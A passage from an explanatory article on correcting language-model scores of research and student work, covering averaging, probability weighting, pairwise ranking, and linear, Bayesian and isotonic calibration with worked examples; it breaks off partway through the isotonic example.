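| "Very strict" added | 3.641 | +0.40 | 0.346 |
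| Half points added | 3.686 | +0.45 | 0.349 |
| Explanation removed | 3.713 | +0.47 | 0.344 |

The most effective of the stricter wordings removed about a third of the offset in ChatGPT's scores, but there is no good evidence that stricter wording improved the ranking. The correlation rose by at most 0.012, which was not statistically significant even with so many reports. Allowing half points raised the mean score slightly, perhaps because more 3s rose to 3.5 than 4s fell to 3.5.

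Stricter wording can have a larger effect on other models. The harshest prompt in Zhu and colleagues' study lowered GPT-5-mini's average rating of ICLR papers by 1.5 points. Qin and colleagues used stricter wording to remove most of one model's offset, but the model's ranking of the work hardly changed.

Asking for low scores can even make the ranking of articles less accurate. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 requests on 2,780 health and life science articles that Thelwall had scored himself. Gemma 3 27B scored every article ten times with each request. When asked for the lowest score an article might get, the model gave lower scores, but their average rank correlation with Thelwall's scores was only 0.283, compared with 0.348 for similar requests for an ordinary score.

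### How much the model reads

Shortening the text improved ChatGPT's ranking of the impact reports far more than any change to the instructions did. Giving it only the title and summary instead of the whole report almost doubled the correlation between its scores and departmental averages. The title alone gave the smallest offset but a lower correlation than the title and summary, so choosing the input with the smallest offset would have produced a worse ranking.

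Earlier research found that models gave more useful scores to journal articles when they were given titles and abstracts than when they were given titles alone or full texts, which is partly why Thelwall and Yaghi used titles and abstracts. Full texts usually raise the scores without making them more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* suggests that models cannot follow complex methods well, so they may treat a long description of methods as a sign of quality, whether or not the methods are good. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* mentions the possibility that the extra details distract the model from the main claims. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

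The best input may also depend on the model. A model that uses a wider range of scores than ChatGPT 4o-mini might benefit from the extra evidence in a full impact report.

### Averaging repeated scores

Averaging several scores for the same article can reveal differences that whole-number scores hide. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* illustrates this with four invented articles, each scored five times:

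| Article | Human score | Model's five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

The model's most common score is 3 for every article, yet the averages put all four in the right order.

A single score is much less informative than an average over many runs. Suppose a model gives one article a 4 in 10% of runs and a better article a 4 in 30% of runs, and gives both a 3 the rest of the time. After one run each, the articles are tied 66% of the time, and the better one is ahead only 27% of the time. After 30 runs each, the better article has the higher average about 97% of the time.

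Averaging doesn't reduce the offset, because the mean of the averages is the same as the mean of all the individual scores. In the table, the model's mean stays at 2.9, while the human mean is 2.5. The averages are also still compressed, with a range of 0.6 points compared with 3 for the human scores.

Thelwall and Mohammadi compared single scores with averages of five scores in 16 tests, and the averages had a higher rank correlation with the reference scores in every test. Further runs add less. When Kousha and Thelwall raised the number of runs from 5 to 30, using the very strict instructions and half points, the correlation for impact reports rose only from 0.349 to 0.356.

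Repeating a request is also inefficient if the model nearly always gives the same score. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose a whole number and the request mentioned the title and abstract, its score changed between runs for only about 1% of articles.

Another option is to average the scores from different models. Thelwall and Mohammadi combined 23 sets of scores from 13 models, some produced with example articles in the prompt. The simple average ranked articles better than the best single set in all six fields when measured against Thelwall's own scores, but in only one field when measured against departmental averages. Even so, a simple average can be calculated without reference scores, which are needed to identify the best single set.

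### Weighting scores by their probability

Repeated runs can be used to estimate how likely a model is to give each score, but some models provide these probabilities directly. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, then chooses one partly at random. Software developers can ask ChatGPT to list the five most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities.

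Thelwall and Yang used this list to calculate a weighted average score. In one of their examples, the token 4 has a probability of 0.3, and the tokens 3 and 2 have probabilities of 0.1 each. The other tokens on the list are not scores, so we ignore them. The three probabilities add up to 0.5, and dividing each by this total gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The weighted score is then:

4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4

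Weighting each possible score by its probability can separate replies that give the same score. Thelwall and Yang asked ChatGPT to score one article five times, and it gave a 3 every time, for an ordinary average of 3. But the probability of a 4 was between 8% and 18%, so the weighted scores were 3.08 to 3.18. Another reply also gave a 3, but a 2 was more likely than a 4, and the weighted score was 2.997.

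They tested the method on 96,800 REF journal articles with ChatGPT 4o-mini, using five runs for each article and departmental averages as the reference. Of the methods they compared, weighting gave the highest correlation in 24 of the 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. The improvement over ordinary averaging was small, and it was least reliable in the arts and humanities, where weighting was the best method in only three of ten fields.

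The method requires a very short reply, so that the first star rating is the final score and not part of a discussion. When Thelwall and Yang took only the most likely score from these short replies, the correlation was lower than with the standard request, which lets ChatGPT write a report first. When they used the probabilities, the correlation was higher than with the standard request. Averaging many more full reports, such as 100 per article, might work better still, but it would be expensive and they did not test it.

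Thelwall and Yang also tried asking ChatGPT for the percentage chance that an article belonged at each level. This worked much worse overall, although it was the best method in five of the smaller fields. More than half of the replies gave the same percentages: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. These articles all have a weighted score of 2.9, so the method created new ties.

The percentages didn't match ChatGPT's behaviour either. When it put the chance of a 3* at 40%, 3* was its most likely score for more than 90% of those articles. Nearly every reply put the chance of a 1* at 10%, but ChatGPT never gave that score. Thelwall and Yang suggest that it was producing a plausible list of percentages with little regard for the article. The token probabilities, in contrast, come from the calculation that produces the score, and they closely matched the scores ChatGPT gave in other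 runs.

Weighting mainly improves the ranking. The weighted score is close to the average that the same request would produce over many runs, so a model that scores too high still does, and its scores stay within a narrow range. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which Google's Gemini did not provide when Thelwall and Yang did their study.

Even when the probabilities are available, weighting by them may not help. Girrbach and colleagues tested several models on pairs of chatbot answers, measuring how often each model gave the higher score to the answer that people or GPT-4 had preferred. Probability weighting raised Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy from 76% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. It failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained to judge answers, because Prometheus did not reply with a bare number as requested. These results are a good reason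 to test the method on each new model, although the study did not use academic papers.

### Fractions and reworded requests

A simpler way to get finer scores is to allow fractions. In a typical run with whole-number scores, Gemma 3 27B gave 2,643 of the 2,780 articles a 3. When the request also listed half points, it gave 1,620 articles a 3 and 916 a 2.5. By our calculation from the published counts, the mean fell from 2.98 to 2.75 and the standard deviation rose from 0.22 to 0.33. In contrast, half points had slightly raised ChatGPT's scores for impact reports.

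When the model could give any value between the whole numbers, it used 14 to 18 different scores in a run. Repeating a request also became more informative, because 29% of scores changed, compared with 3% to 5% for similar whole-number requests. The average rank correlation was 0.377, a modest improvement on the 0.348 for a request that listed only the four whole numbers.

Allowing fractional scores does not help every model. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* also tested ChatGPT 4.1-mini, whose correlations were lower when the request allowed fractions. Llama 4 Scout gave only four fractional scores in more than 161,000 replies. Allowing fractions did not make Gemma use the bottom of the scale either, as it never gave a score below 2 in more than 1.6 million requests of all kinds.

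Even minor changes in wording affected how the models ranked papers. Among requests telling Gemma that its score should be "based on the title and abstract", the correlations ranged from 0.176 to 0.279, although the requests all meant the same thing. Most requests without the phrase did better. For ChatGPT 4.1-mini, the requests with the phrase worked best. Across all 58 requests, those that worked well for Gemma tended to work badly for ChatGPT, so a wording chosen for one model may be a poor choice for another. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* kept the standard REF instructions and ChatGPT's default settings because alternatives had not improved the results in an earlier test.

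Averaging scores over different wordings of a request removes the need to find the best one. With ten scores per article either way, mixing equivalent wordings raised Gemma's correlation for the basic whole-number request from 0.348 to 0.373. In 11 of 15 sets of requests, the mixture did at least as well as the best single wording.

The other five models improved more. For example, Qwen3 32B's best single request had a correlation of 0.326, while averaging its scores from all 58 requests gave a correlation of 0.433. But these models answered each request only once, so this compares one score with an average of 58. Much of the improvement may come from having more scores rather than more varied wording. The test with Gemma is fairer, and suggests that variety alone has a small benefit.

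### Example articles

Scored examples in the prompt should, in principle, show a model how the human scale works. Thelwall and Mohammadi placed four articles from the same field before the one to be scored, one at each level from 1* to 4*. For every request, they chose the example for each level at random from two candidates.

The examples improved the rank correlation with Thelwall's scores for six of ten models, and with departmental averages for nine of ten. They also widened the range of scores, especially for Llama 4 Scout, although that model sometimes scored all five articles by mistake. They did not generally lower the mean score, even though every prompt included a 1* article.

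The models may not have learned anything from the examples. The examples changed from run to run, so they may have helped only by making the replies more varied, as different wordings did for Gemma. Articles in the same field can also be hard to compare. In one case, Qwen3 32B's written reasoning compared a study relevant to forest management with one about the chemistry of hydrogen peroxide. Gemma's reports didn't seem to mention the examples. Using the same four examples in every run would help to separate the effect of the examples from that of variety.

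Results from conference papers also leave it unclear whether example papers reduce the offset. When the models were given examples, GPT-5-mini's average rating fell by half a point in Zhu and colleagues' study, but GPT-4o-mini's offset grew by almost 0.4 points in Huang and Zhou's.

### Comparing papers in pairs

Instead of asking for a score, we can show a model two papers and ask which is better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, did this with GPT-4o mini and 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024. They converted the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each paper i a quality score βᵢ and assumes that:

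probability that i beats j = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

A computer then finds the quality scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If one paper would beat another in three out of four comparisons, their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the results as well as scores of 5.1 and 4.

Pairwise comparison removes the offset because the model compares papers with each other instead of scoring each one on a scale. It can't rate both papers in a pair as excellent, so its scores can't pile up at the top. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) adds that comparisons should be less affected than scores by changes of model or prompt, provided the model's preferences are reasonably consistent. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) similarly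 argues for training models to compare papers, because what they learn then doesn't depend on one conference's rating scale.

Zhang and colleagues tested the order by using each method to choose as many papers as the conference had accepted, then counting the chosen papers' citations. For the single ratings, three GPT-4o mini reviewers assessed each paper and another combined their reviews into a rating from 1 to 10. Most of these ratings were 6 or 7.

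| How the papers were chosen | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|
| At random | 8.56 |
| Single ratings by GPT-4o mini | 11.41 |
| ICLR's human decisions | 19.36 |
| Pairwise comparisons by GPT-4o mini | 20.00 |

The comparisons look far better than the single ratings, but they also used far more data. The full ranking used about 3 million comparisons, more than 800 per paper, at an estimated cost of $1,350. Most of the improvement came within the first 100,000 comparisons, but that is still about 28 per paper, while the single ratings used three reviews per paper. Averaging 28 single ratings per paper might have narrowed the difference. In Huang and Zhou's smaller study of ICLR papers, pairwise comparison ranked the papers no better than single scores did.

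Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and they gave the human decisions an advantage because accepted papers get more attention. The pairwise ranking did less well when compared directly with those decisions. It selected 41% of the papers the conference accepted, while a random choice of the same size would have selected 31%.

Some of the disagreement varied with a paper's topic and institution. The human reviewers accepted 50% of papers on learning theory and 32% of papers on robotics, while the pairwise ranking accepted 12% and 56%. The ranking also favoured a few institutions. Ten institutions produced 37% of its top papers, compared with 27% of the human reviewers' top papers. Comparing papers in pairs prevents a model from rating them all too highly, but the model can still favour some kinds of paper over others.

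The result is also only a ranking. It could help a conference find borderline papers that need another human reviewer, which is what *Allocate Marginal Reviews* proposes. But it can't show whether the best paper in a set deserves a 4* or a 2*. To turn the quality scores into grades, we would need human scores for at least some of the papers.

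## How does a linear transformation correct the scores?

Once some articles have both a raw score and a human score, we can use them as a calibration set to work out how the model's scale relates to the human one. The simplest assumption is that a straight line connects the two scales:

corrected score = a + c × raw score

The constant a shifts every score, and the slope c widens or narrows their spread. The order of the scores stays the same as long as c is positive.

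### Shifting, regression and equating

Three linear corrections are common, and they differ only in how they set a and c. As before, m stands for the model's scores, h for the human scores and r for the correlation between them.

A mean shift subtracts the offset and leaves the spread alone:

corrected score = raw score − (mean of m − mean of h)

Least-squares regression finds the line with the smallest mean squared error on the calibration set:

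corrected score = mean of h + r × (SD(h) / SD(m)) × (raw score − mean of m)

Linear equating gives the corrected scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. Exam designers use it to make scores on two versions of a test comparable. Its formula is the regression formula without r:

corrected score = mean of h + (SD(h) / SD(m)) × (raw score − mean of m)

Suppose the human scores for a set of articles have a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The model's scores have a mean of 2.99 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the correlation is 0.6. The model is therefore 0.24 too generous, and its scores spread only a third as widely as the human ones. The three formulas become:

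- Mean shift: raw score − 0.24
- Regression: 1.8 × raw score − 2.63
- Linear equating: 3 × raw score − 6.22

| Correction | A raw 2.6 becomes | A raw 3.4 becomes | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 3.40 | 0.25 | 0.458 | 0.33 |
| Mean shift | 2.36 | 3.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Regression | 2.05 | 3.49 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
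| Linear equating | 1.58 | 3.98 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In the earlier split of the mean squared error, the offset contributes 0.24², or 0.058, to the raw error of 0.458, and the mean shift removes exactly that amount. Regression gives the lowest error any straight line can achieve, (1 − 0.6²) × 0.75² = 0.36. Equating leaves an error of 2 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.75² = 0.45, only slightly less than the raw error.

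### Why the right spread gives larger errors

Articles with a raw score of 3.24 are one standard deviation above the model's mean. Because the correlation is 0.6, their human scores average only 0.6 of a standard deviation above the human mean, or 3.20. Regression gives these articles 3.20, while equating gives them 3.50, which is 0.30 too high on average. For articles one standard deviation below the model's mean, equating gives 2.00, while the human scores average 2.30.

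Stretching the scores also enlarges the model's errors of order, as we saw earlier. Regression allows for this by stretching less.

A regression line also works in only one direction. The line that predicts one score from another is not the reverse of the line that predicts the second from the first, an observation Paul Holland traces to Galton in 1888. In our example, regression turns a raw score of 3.24 into 3.20, but predicting the model's score from a human score of 3.20 gives 3.08, not 3.24. With equating, a score converted from one exam to another should convert back to itself, and *Linking or Equating Scores* treats this symmetry as a defining requirement.

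That requirement makes sense for two versions of an exam, which measure the same thing about equally well. A language model and a panel of experts don't meet this condition. Regression is the better choice for estimating the score that experts would give a single article.

Equating is useful for a different purpose, such as estimating how many of a department's articles would get a high grade. If the scores in our example are roughly bell-shaped, the experts would score 16% of the articles above 3.5. Equating also puts 16% above 3.5, while regression puts only 5% there and a mean shift about 0.1%. However, these may not be the same articles that the experts would score above 3.5.

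We can calculate how strong the correlation has to be before equating improves single scores:

- If r is below 0.5, equating has a larger mean squared error than giving every article the human mean.
- Equating a compressed model's scores beats a simple mean shift only if r is above (1 + k) / 2, where k is SD(m) / SD(h).

In the example k is one third, so the correlation would have to be above 0.67. At 0.6, a mean shift is more accurate.

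Disagreement among the experts also affects equating. Random noise in the human scores raises SD(h) and lowers r in the same proportion, so the regression slope stays about the same, but the equating slope grows. With the ICLR ratings described earlier, equating a model's scores to single ratings would stretch them about 1.6 times as much as equating them to averages of four ratings, for the same papers and model.

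### Results for conference papers and student assignments

When a model's scores are far too high on average, a mean shift alone can remove most of the error. Qin and colleagues scored 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers with DeepSeek-V3.2. With an ordinary review prompt, its ratings were 1.33 points too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1.127. From these figures we can calculate a mean squared error of 3.04. Subtracting 1.33 from every rating would reduce it to 1.27.

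Subtracting a constant from the ordinary prompt's ratings would have produced slightly smaller errors than a stricter prompt did, and kept the better ranking. In the stricter prompt, the researchers told the model to be as selective as an area chair and to choose the lower rating when undecided. The offset fell to 0.20 and the mean squared error to 1.37, but the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.387, compared with 0.423 for the ordinary prompt. Calculating the constant requires human ratings, but so does checking that a stricter prompt has worked.

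A shift can also make a model's ratings more useful for deciding which papers to accept, since lowering every rating has the same effect as raising the acceptance threshold. When Huang and Zhou moved the threshold for GPT-4o-mini's ratings to reject the same share of papers as the human ratings did, agreement on 11,513 submissions rose from a kappa of 0.004 to 0.112. Agreement was still poor because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the papers.

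Qin and colleagues also applied linear equating to four models' ratings, using one line per model for all research areas. The corrected ratings matched the human mean overall, as the formula guarantees, but not in every area, because a single line can't correct errors that differ between fields. In generative models and reinforcement learning, the average error was at most 0.11 points. In learning theory, all four models' corrected ratings were 0.36 to 0.62 points too low, while in the area covering AI ethics they were too high.

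To find out whether equating helps or harms, researchers need to fit the correction on some items and test it on others. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, marked from 0 to 100. They fitted the corrections on 153 and tested them on the other 608. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

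All three models gave lower marks than the university staff on average, so the mean shift had to raise their marks. The table shows the results for Claude, which had the largest offset.

| Claude's marks | Mean absolute error | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.39 | 0.393 |
| Raised by 3.9 points | 6.71 | 0.459 |
| Equated to the human mean and spread | 7.58 | 0.491 |

The shift improved both kappa and the typical error. Equating improved kappa further but made the typical error larger than it was before any correction. Similarly, in our invented example, equating had the highest kappa and almost the highest error. Kappa penalises a difference in spread, so it can rise even as the individual marks get worse.

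The formula for k explains why equating did so badly here. The spread of the models' marks was 46% to 83% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Even where the models' marks were most compressed, equating needed a correlation of at least 0.73 to beat a shift on squared error. The highest rank correlation for any single model was 0.67.

A shift reduced GPT-5.4's typical error by about 0.37 points but did not reliably improve Gemini's marks, which had almost no offset to remove. Even for Claude, a shift can't help every student. The models' marks were too low overall but much too high for the weakest assignments, so adding 3.9 points made the marks for those assignments even more generous.

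Corsi and colleagues did not test regression, but their figures suggest that it would sometimes have narrowed the spread of the marks instead of widening it. At Nottingham, Claude's marks spread 83% as widely as the human marks, with a rank correlation of 0.456. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the regression slope would be 0.456 / 0.83, or about 0.55. Regression would then have narrowed the spread of Claude's marks further, even though they already varied less than the human marks, because they did not predict the human marks well enough to justify that much variation.

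### Thelwall's 51 articles

The best-known linear correction for research quality scores comes from Thelwall (2024), in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*. He reused the 51 information science articles from his first test, which he had scored himself. This time he sent them to three versions of ChatGPT through OpenAI's API, which let him have each article scored 30 times. He compared three inputs: the title, the title and abstract, and the text without tables, figures or references.

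GPT-4o's average scores from titles and abstracts had the highest rank correlation with his own, at 0.678. Their mean was 2.99, while his was 2.75. Least-squares regression gave this correction:

corrected score = 2.05 × raw score − 3.40

The formula lowers a raw score of 3.0 to 2.75 and a 2.5 to 1.73. Above about 3.24 it raises scores, so a 3.5 becomes 3.78. The model's scores were too high on average, but they were also compressed into too narrow a range, so the highest ones needed to go up.

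The correction reduced the mean absolute deviation from Thelwall's scores (also called the mean absolute error) from 0.62 to 0.50. Guessing his average score of 2.75 for every article would have given a deviation of about 0.72. The deviation was 14% lower than that for the raw scores and 31% lower for the corrected scores.

Thelwall fitted a separate line for each combination of model and text. The fourth column below shows the result of applying each line to a raw score of 3.0.

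| Model and text | Mean raw score | Correction | A raw 3.0 becomes | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, title | 2.49 | 1.57 × raw − 1.16 | 3.55 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, title and abstract | 2.75 | 2.26 × raw − 3.46 | 3.32 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, main text | 3.03 | 3.38 × raw − 7.49 | 2.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini, title and abstract | 2.93 | 2.07 × raw − 3.32 | 2.89 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
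| GPT-4o mini, main text | 3.22 | 1.61 × raw − 2.44 | 2.39 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, title and abstract | 2.99 | 2.05 × raw − 3.40 | 2.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, main text | 3.16 | 2.28 × raw − 4.44 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Linear transformation can correct a raw score of 3.0 to anything from 2.39 to 3.55, depending on the model and the text. It can also help a model whose scores are right on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean score from titles and abstracts was the same as Thelwall's, so a mean shift would have changed nothing, but regression cut the typical error from 0.60 to 0.51 by stretching the scores.

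The formulas also apply only to averages of 30 replies. A single reply is usually a whole number, and GPT-4o's formula would turn a 4 into 4.8 and a 2 into 0.7, both outside the REF scale. Single replies vary more than averages and correlate less well with human scores, so a line fitted to them would have a smaller slope.

The evidence behind these numbers is limited. All the articles are by one author in one field, and the scores are his opinions of his own work. The set includes articles that journals had rejected or he never submitted, so the quality probably varies more than in most REF submissions. A model can rank articles more easily when their quality varies this much, and Thelwall expects lower correlations elsewhere.

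He also tested each line on the articles he had used to fit it, which makes the corrected scores look more accurate than they are. This effect is probably small for a line with only two constants. By a standard approximation, the error of 0.50 would rise to about 0.52 on new articles of the same kind. The larger risk is that another author's articles, or another expert's standards, would need a different line. Thelwall recommends that users fit their own line to at least 50 articles they have scored.

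Thelwall has since become more cautious about linear transformations. He and Yang note that ChatGPT's scores need rescaling to be useful, but that the right rescaling may not be linear.

### Adding uncertainty to the line

A formula such as 2.05 × raw score − 3.40 is less precise than its decimal places suggest. With 51 articles and a correlation of about 0.68, a standard 95% interval for the slope runs from roughly 1.4 to 2.7. A raw score of 3.5 would be corrected to about 3.5 at the low end of that interval and about 4.1 at the high end.

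*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes a Bayesian version of regression that reports this uncertainty. It assumes that each reference score equals a + c × raw score plus a random error, and that these errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Before using any data, it starts with broad ranges of plausible values for a, c and σ, with the ranges for a and c centred on the values that leave the scores unchanged (a = 0 and c = 1). It then uses the calibration set to narrow these ranges. This gives a collection of plausible lines, which we can use to calculate a corrected score and an interval around it.

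The interval for a single item has to cover uncertainty about both where the line lies and how far the item falls from it. More calibration data reduces only the uncertainty about the line. In our invented example, even if the regression line were known perfectly, the human scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.6 around it. An article with a corrected score of 3.2 would then have a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 4.4, which covers two thirds of the REF scale and extends beyond the top.

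Morandi tested the method on answers written by chatbots, not on academic work. The reference scores, from 1 to 5, came from GPT-4, and a simulated judge supplied the raw scores. Morandi designed this judge to be too strict by about 0.7 points, to compress the scale and to depart from a straight line. With 100 calibration items, the Bayesian method produced this correction:

corrected score = 0.86 × raw score + 1.10

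A raw score of 3 becomes 3.68, and the estimated σ of 0.48 gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 4.6. The method assumes that σ is the same along the whole scale, but Morandi made the simulated judge more erratic towards both ends. The intervals are therefore likely to be too wide in the middle and too narrow near the ends. Morandi does not report how often the reference scores fell inside the intervals.

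The study compared this line with a small neural network, which can learn a curved relationship between raw and reference scores. Both methods used the same calibration items, and Morandi tested both on 200 other items.

| Method | Calibration items | Mean absolute error | Difference from the reference distribution (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
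| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The linear transformation and the network each halve the error with 100 items. The network keeps improving with another 1,400, but the linear transformation doesn't, because it has only two constants and a straight line can't fit a curve.

Morandi concludes that the line is a better choice than the network with about 100 items, mainly because the line's scores matched the reference distribution more closely. But that result came from one random split and may be due to chance. When Morandi repeated the linear fit on 50 different splits, using a faster method that gives almost the same line, the average difference from the reference distribution was 0.060, about the same as the network's 0.058. Morandi did not repeat the network's test, so we can't tell which method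 is usually better with 100 items.

The network's success with 1,500 items is also partly due to the test's design, since Morandi chose to simulate a judge whose scores no linear transformation could fully correct. The judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with the reference scores, far higher than language models usually achieve on academic work. With weaker correlations, random scatter would make any curve in the relationship harder to detect.

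The Bayesian method can also fit related lines for several scoring guides together. If one guide has only five calibration items, the method also uses data from the other guides to estimate its line, which moves it towards the average of their lines. Research assessors could use this for small fields with few scored articles, but Morandi's experiment did not test it because the experiment used only one scoring guide.

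Morandi also suggests treating a slope that is probably below 0.3 as a warning that the judge's scores are nearly unrelated to human opinion and that no correction will help. The correlation is a safer check, because the slope also depends on the ratio of the two spreads and could miss a poor judge whose scores are severely compressed. In the funding call described earlier, where Gemma's scores spread only 28% as widely as the human ones, a correlation of only 0.1 would give a slope of 0.36, which is above the threshold.

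### Formulas with fixed constants

Some systems use a linear correction without fitting it to human scores. Angulo de Lafuente, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-P2P v7.0*, describe a platform where AI agents publish papers and a group of language models scores them from 0 to 10. They report that the models' scores are about 1.5 to 2 points too high. After applying several penalties and caps, the platform corrects every score with the same formula:

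corrected score = 0.82 × raw score + 0.5

| Raw score | Corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 2.14 | +0.14 |
| 5 | 4.60 | −0.40 |
| 8 | 7.06 | −0.94 |
| 10 | 8.70 | −1.30 |

The formula raises every score below about 2.8 and lowers higher scores by at most 1.3 points, which is less than the inflation it is meant to remove. It also reduces the spread of the scores by 18%. Angulo de Lafuente and colleagues say they narrowed the range to stop trivial papers from scoring above about 7.

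A slope below 1 can be right. Regression would give one whenever the correlation is lower than the ratio of the model's spread to the human spread, as it probably was for Claude's marks at Nottingham. But we need human scores to check this, and the platform's developers acknowledge that they have not compared its scores with expert reviews. They also had only about 50 papers. Their evidence doesn't show that 0.82 and 0.5 are better than other constants.

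Results from ICLR suggest that the formula could fit other models badly. Applied to the average scores in Fichtl and colleagues' study, it would lower GPT-5's from 6.8 to 6.1 and Llama 4 Scout's from 7.9 to 7.0, still 1.8 and 2.7 points too high. GPT-5.4's ratings of ICLR 2025 papers were already below the human average, and the formula would lower them further.

Constants fitted to a model's scores for one conference may not suit the same model's scores for another. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were 1.50 points too high for ICLR 2023 and 2.43 too high for NeurIPS 2022. Subtracting 1.50 from the NeurIPS ratings would leave them 0.93 points too high.

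### Combining several scores

A regression can also use several raw scores for each paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online service that writes reviews of research papers, uses this method to produce an overall rating. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, explain that the model doesn't choose the rating itself. It scores a paper on seven criteria: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the research community and how well the paper relates to earlier work. A linear regression then converts these scores into a rating on ICLR's scale:

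rating = a + c₁ × originality + c₂ × importance + … + c₇ × relation to earlier work

This formula can change the order of the papers, unlike a line fitted to one score. Suppose paper A scores 8 for soundness and 4 for clarity, while paper B scores 5 and 9. A simple average puts B ahead by 7 to 6. If human ratings depend mostly on soundness, the regression might weight soundness at 0.8 and clarity at 0.2, which would put A ahead by 7.2 to 5.8.

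Jiang and Ng fitted the weights on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested them on another 147. The system's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, about the same as the 0.41 between two human reviewers. They conclude that the system is approaching human-level performance.

A model that matches one reviewer can still improve, because a single human rating is very noisy. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.41 and their errors are independent, a judge who perfectly predicted the average of a very large panel would correlate at about 0.64 with one reviewer. Jiang and Ng don't publish the weights or the average error in points, so we can't tell how much of the overscoring the regression removed. They also don't compare the regression's ranking with the ranking from a single overall score by the same model.

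*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized (2026)* describes a similar method for university admissions essays. The researchers regressed human quality ratings on seven scores from a language model, then used the weights to estimate the quality of every essay in their data. They also gave each rater a separate constant, so that a harsh rater's low scores would not distort the weights. Before fitting the regression, they removed 22 ratings in which the rater thought the essay was very likely written by AI, because those raters had penalised the essays heavily for it.

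## When is a curved or stepwise transformation better?

A linear transformation uses the same slope for every score, so it assumes that a difference of 0.2 between two raw scores means the same difference in quality at the bottom of the model's range as at the top. If that assumption is wrong, a curve or a series of steps can fit the human scores better, though it usually needs more calibration data.

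### Where a straight line fails

If a model overrates weak work more than strong work, and the overrating shrinks at a constant rate as the raw scores rise, a straight line with a slope above 1 removes it. When the overrating shrinks unevenly, the correction needs a curve or steps.

Suppose a model's scores bunch in the upper part of the REF scale, with the same number of articles at each of five raw scores. The third column shows how far each raw score exceeds the experts' average. The last two columns show the scores given by the least-squares line (2.35 × raw score − 5.31) and their remaining errors.

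| Raw score | Average human score | Overrating | Score from the line | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1.74 | −0.26 |
| 3.2 | 2.1 | +1.1 | 2.21 | +0.11 |
| 3.4 | 2.4 | +1.0 | 2.68 | +0.28 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | +0.6 | 3.15 | +0.15 |
| 3.8 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 3.62 | −0.28 |

The model overrates the lowest three groups by about a star, and then the overrating disappears within 0.4 of a point. A difference of 0.2 on the model's scale corresponds to 0.9 on the experts' scale near the top, but only 0.1 at the bottom. The straight line has the same slope throughout, so its scores are too low at both ends and too high in the middle. It also turns a raw 4.0 into 4.09, which is off the scale.

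Plotting a line's remaining errors against the raw scores will show any pattern like this, but in a small calibration set the pattern may be due to chance. In Langfeldt and colleagues' table of 58 articles, ChatGPT-4o's average rose by 0.1 from the department's lowest level to the next, then by 0.4, then by 0.1 again. These increases look uneven, but only three articles were at the lowest level.

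A curve can stretch a crowded part of the scale, but like any correction formula it does nothing for a complete ceiling.

### Isotonic regression by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only one thing about the shape of the relationship: a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected score. Among the corrections that obey this rule, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. That correction is usually found with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, for which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) cites work from 1955.

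Take five articles with raw scores of 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6, to which experts gave 2, 1.5, 3, 2.5 and 4. We go through the human scores in order of raw score, and whenever one is lower than the one before it, we replace both with their average:

1. The second human score, 1.5, is below the first, 2. We pool them, and both become 1.75.
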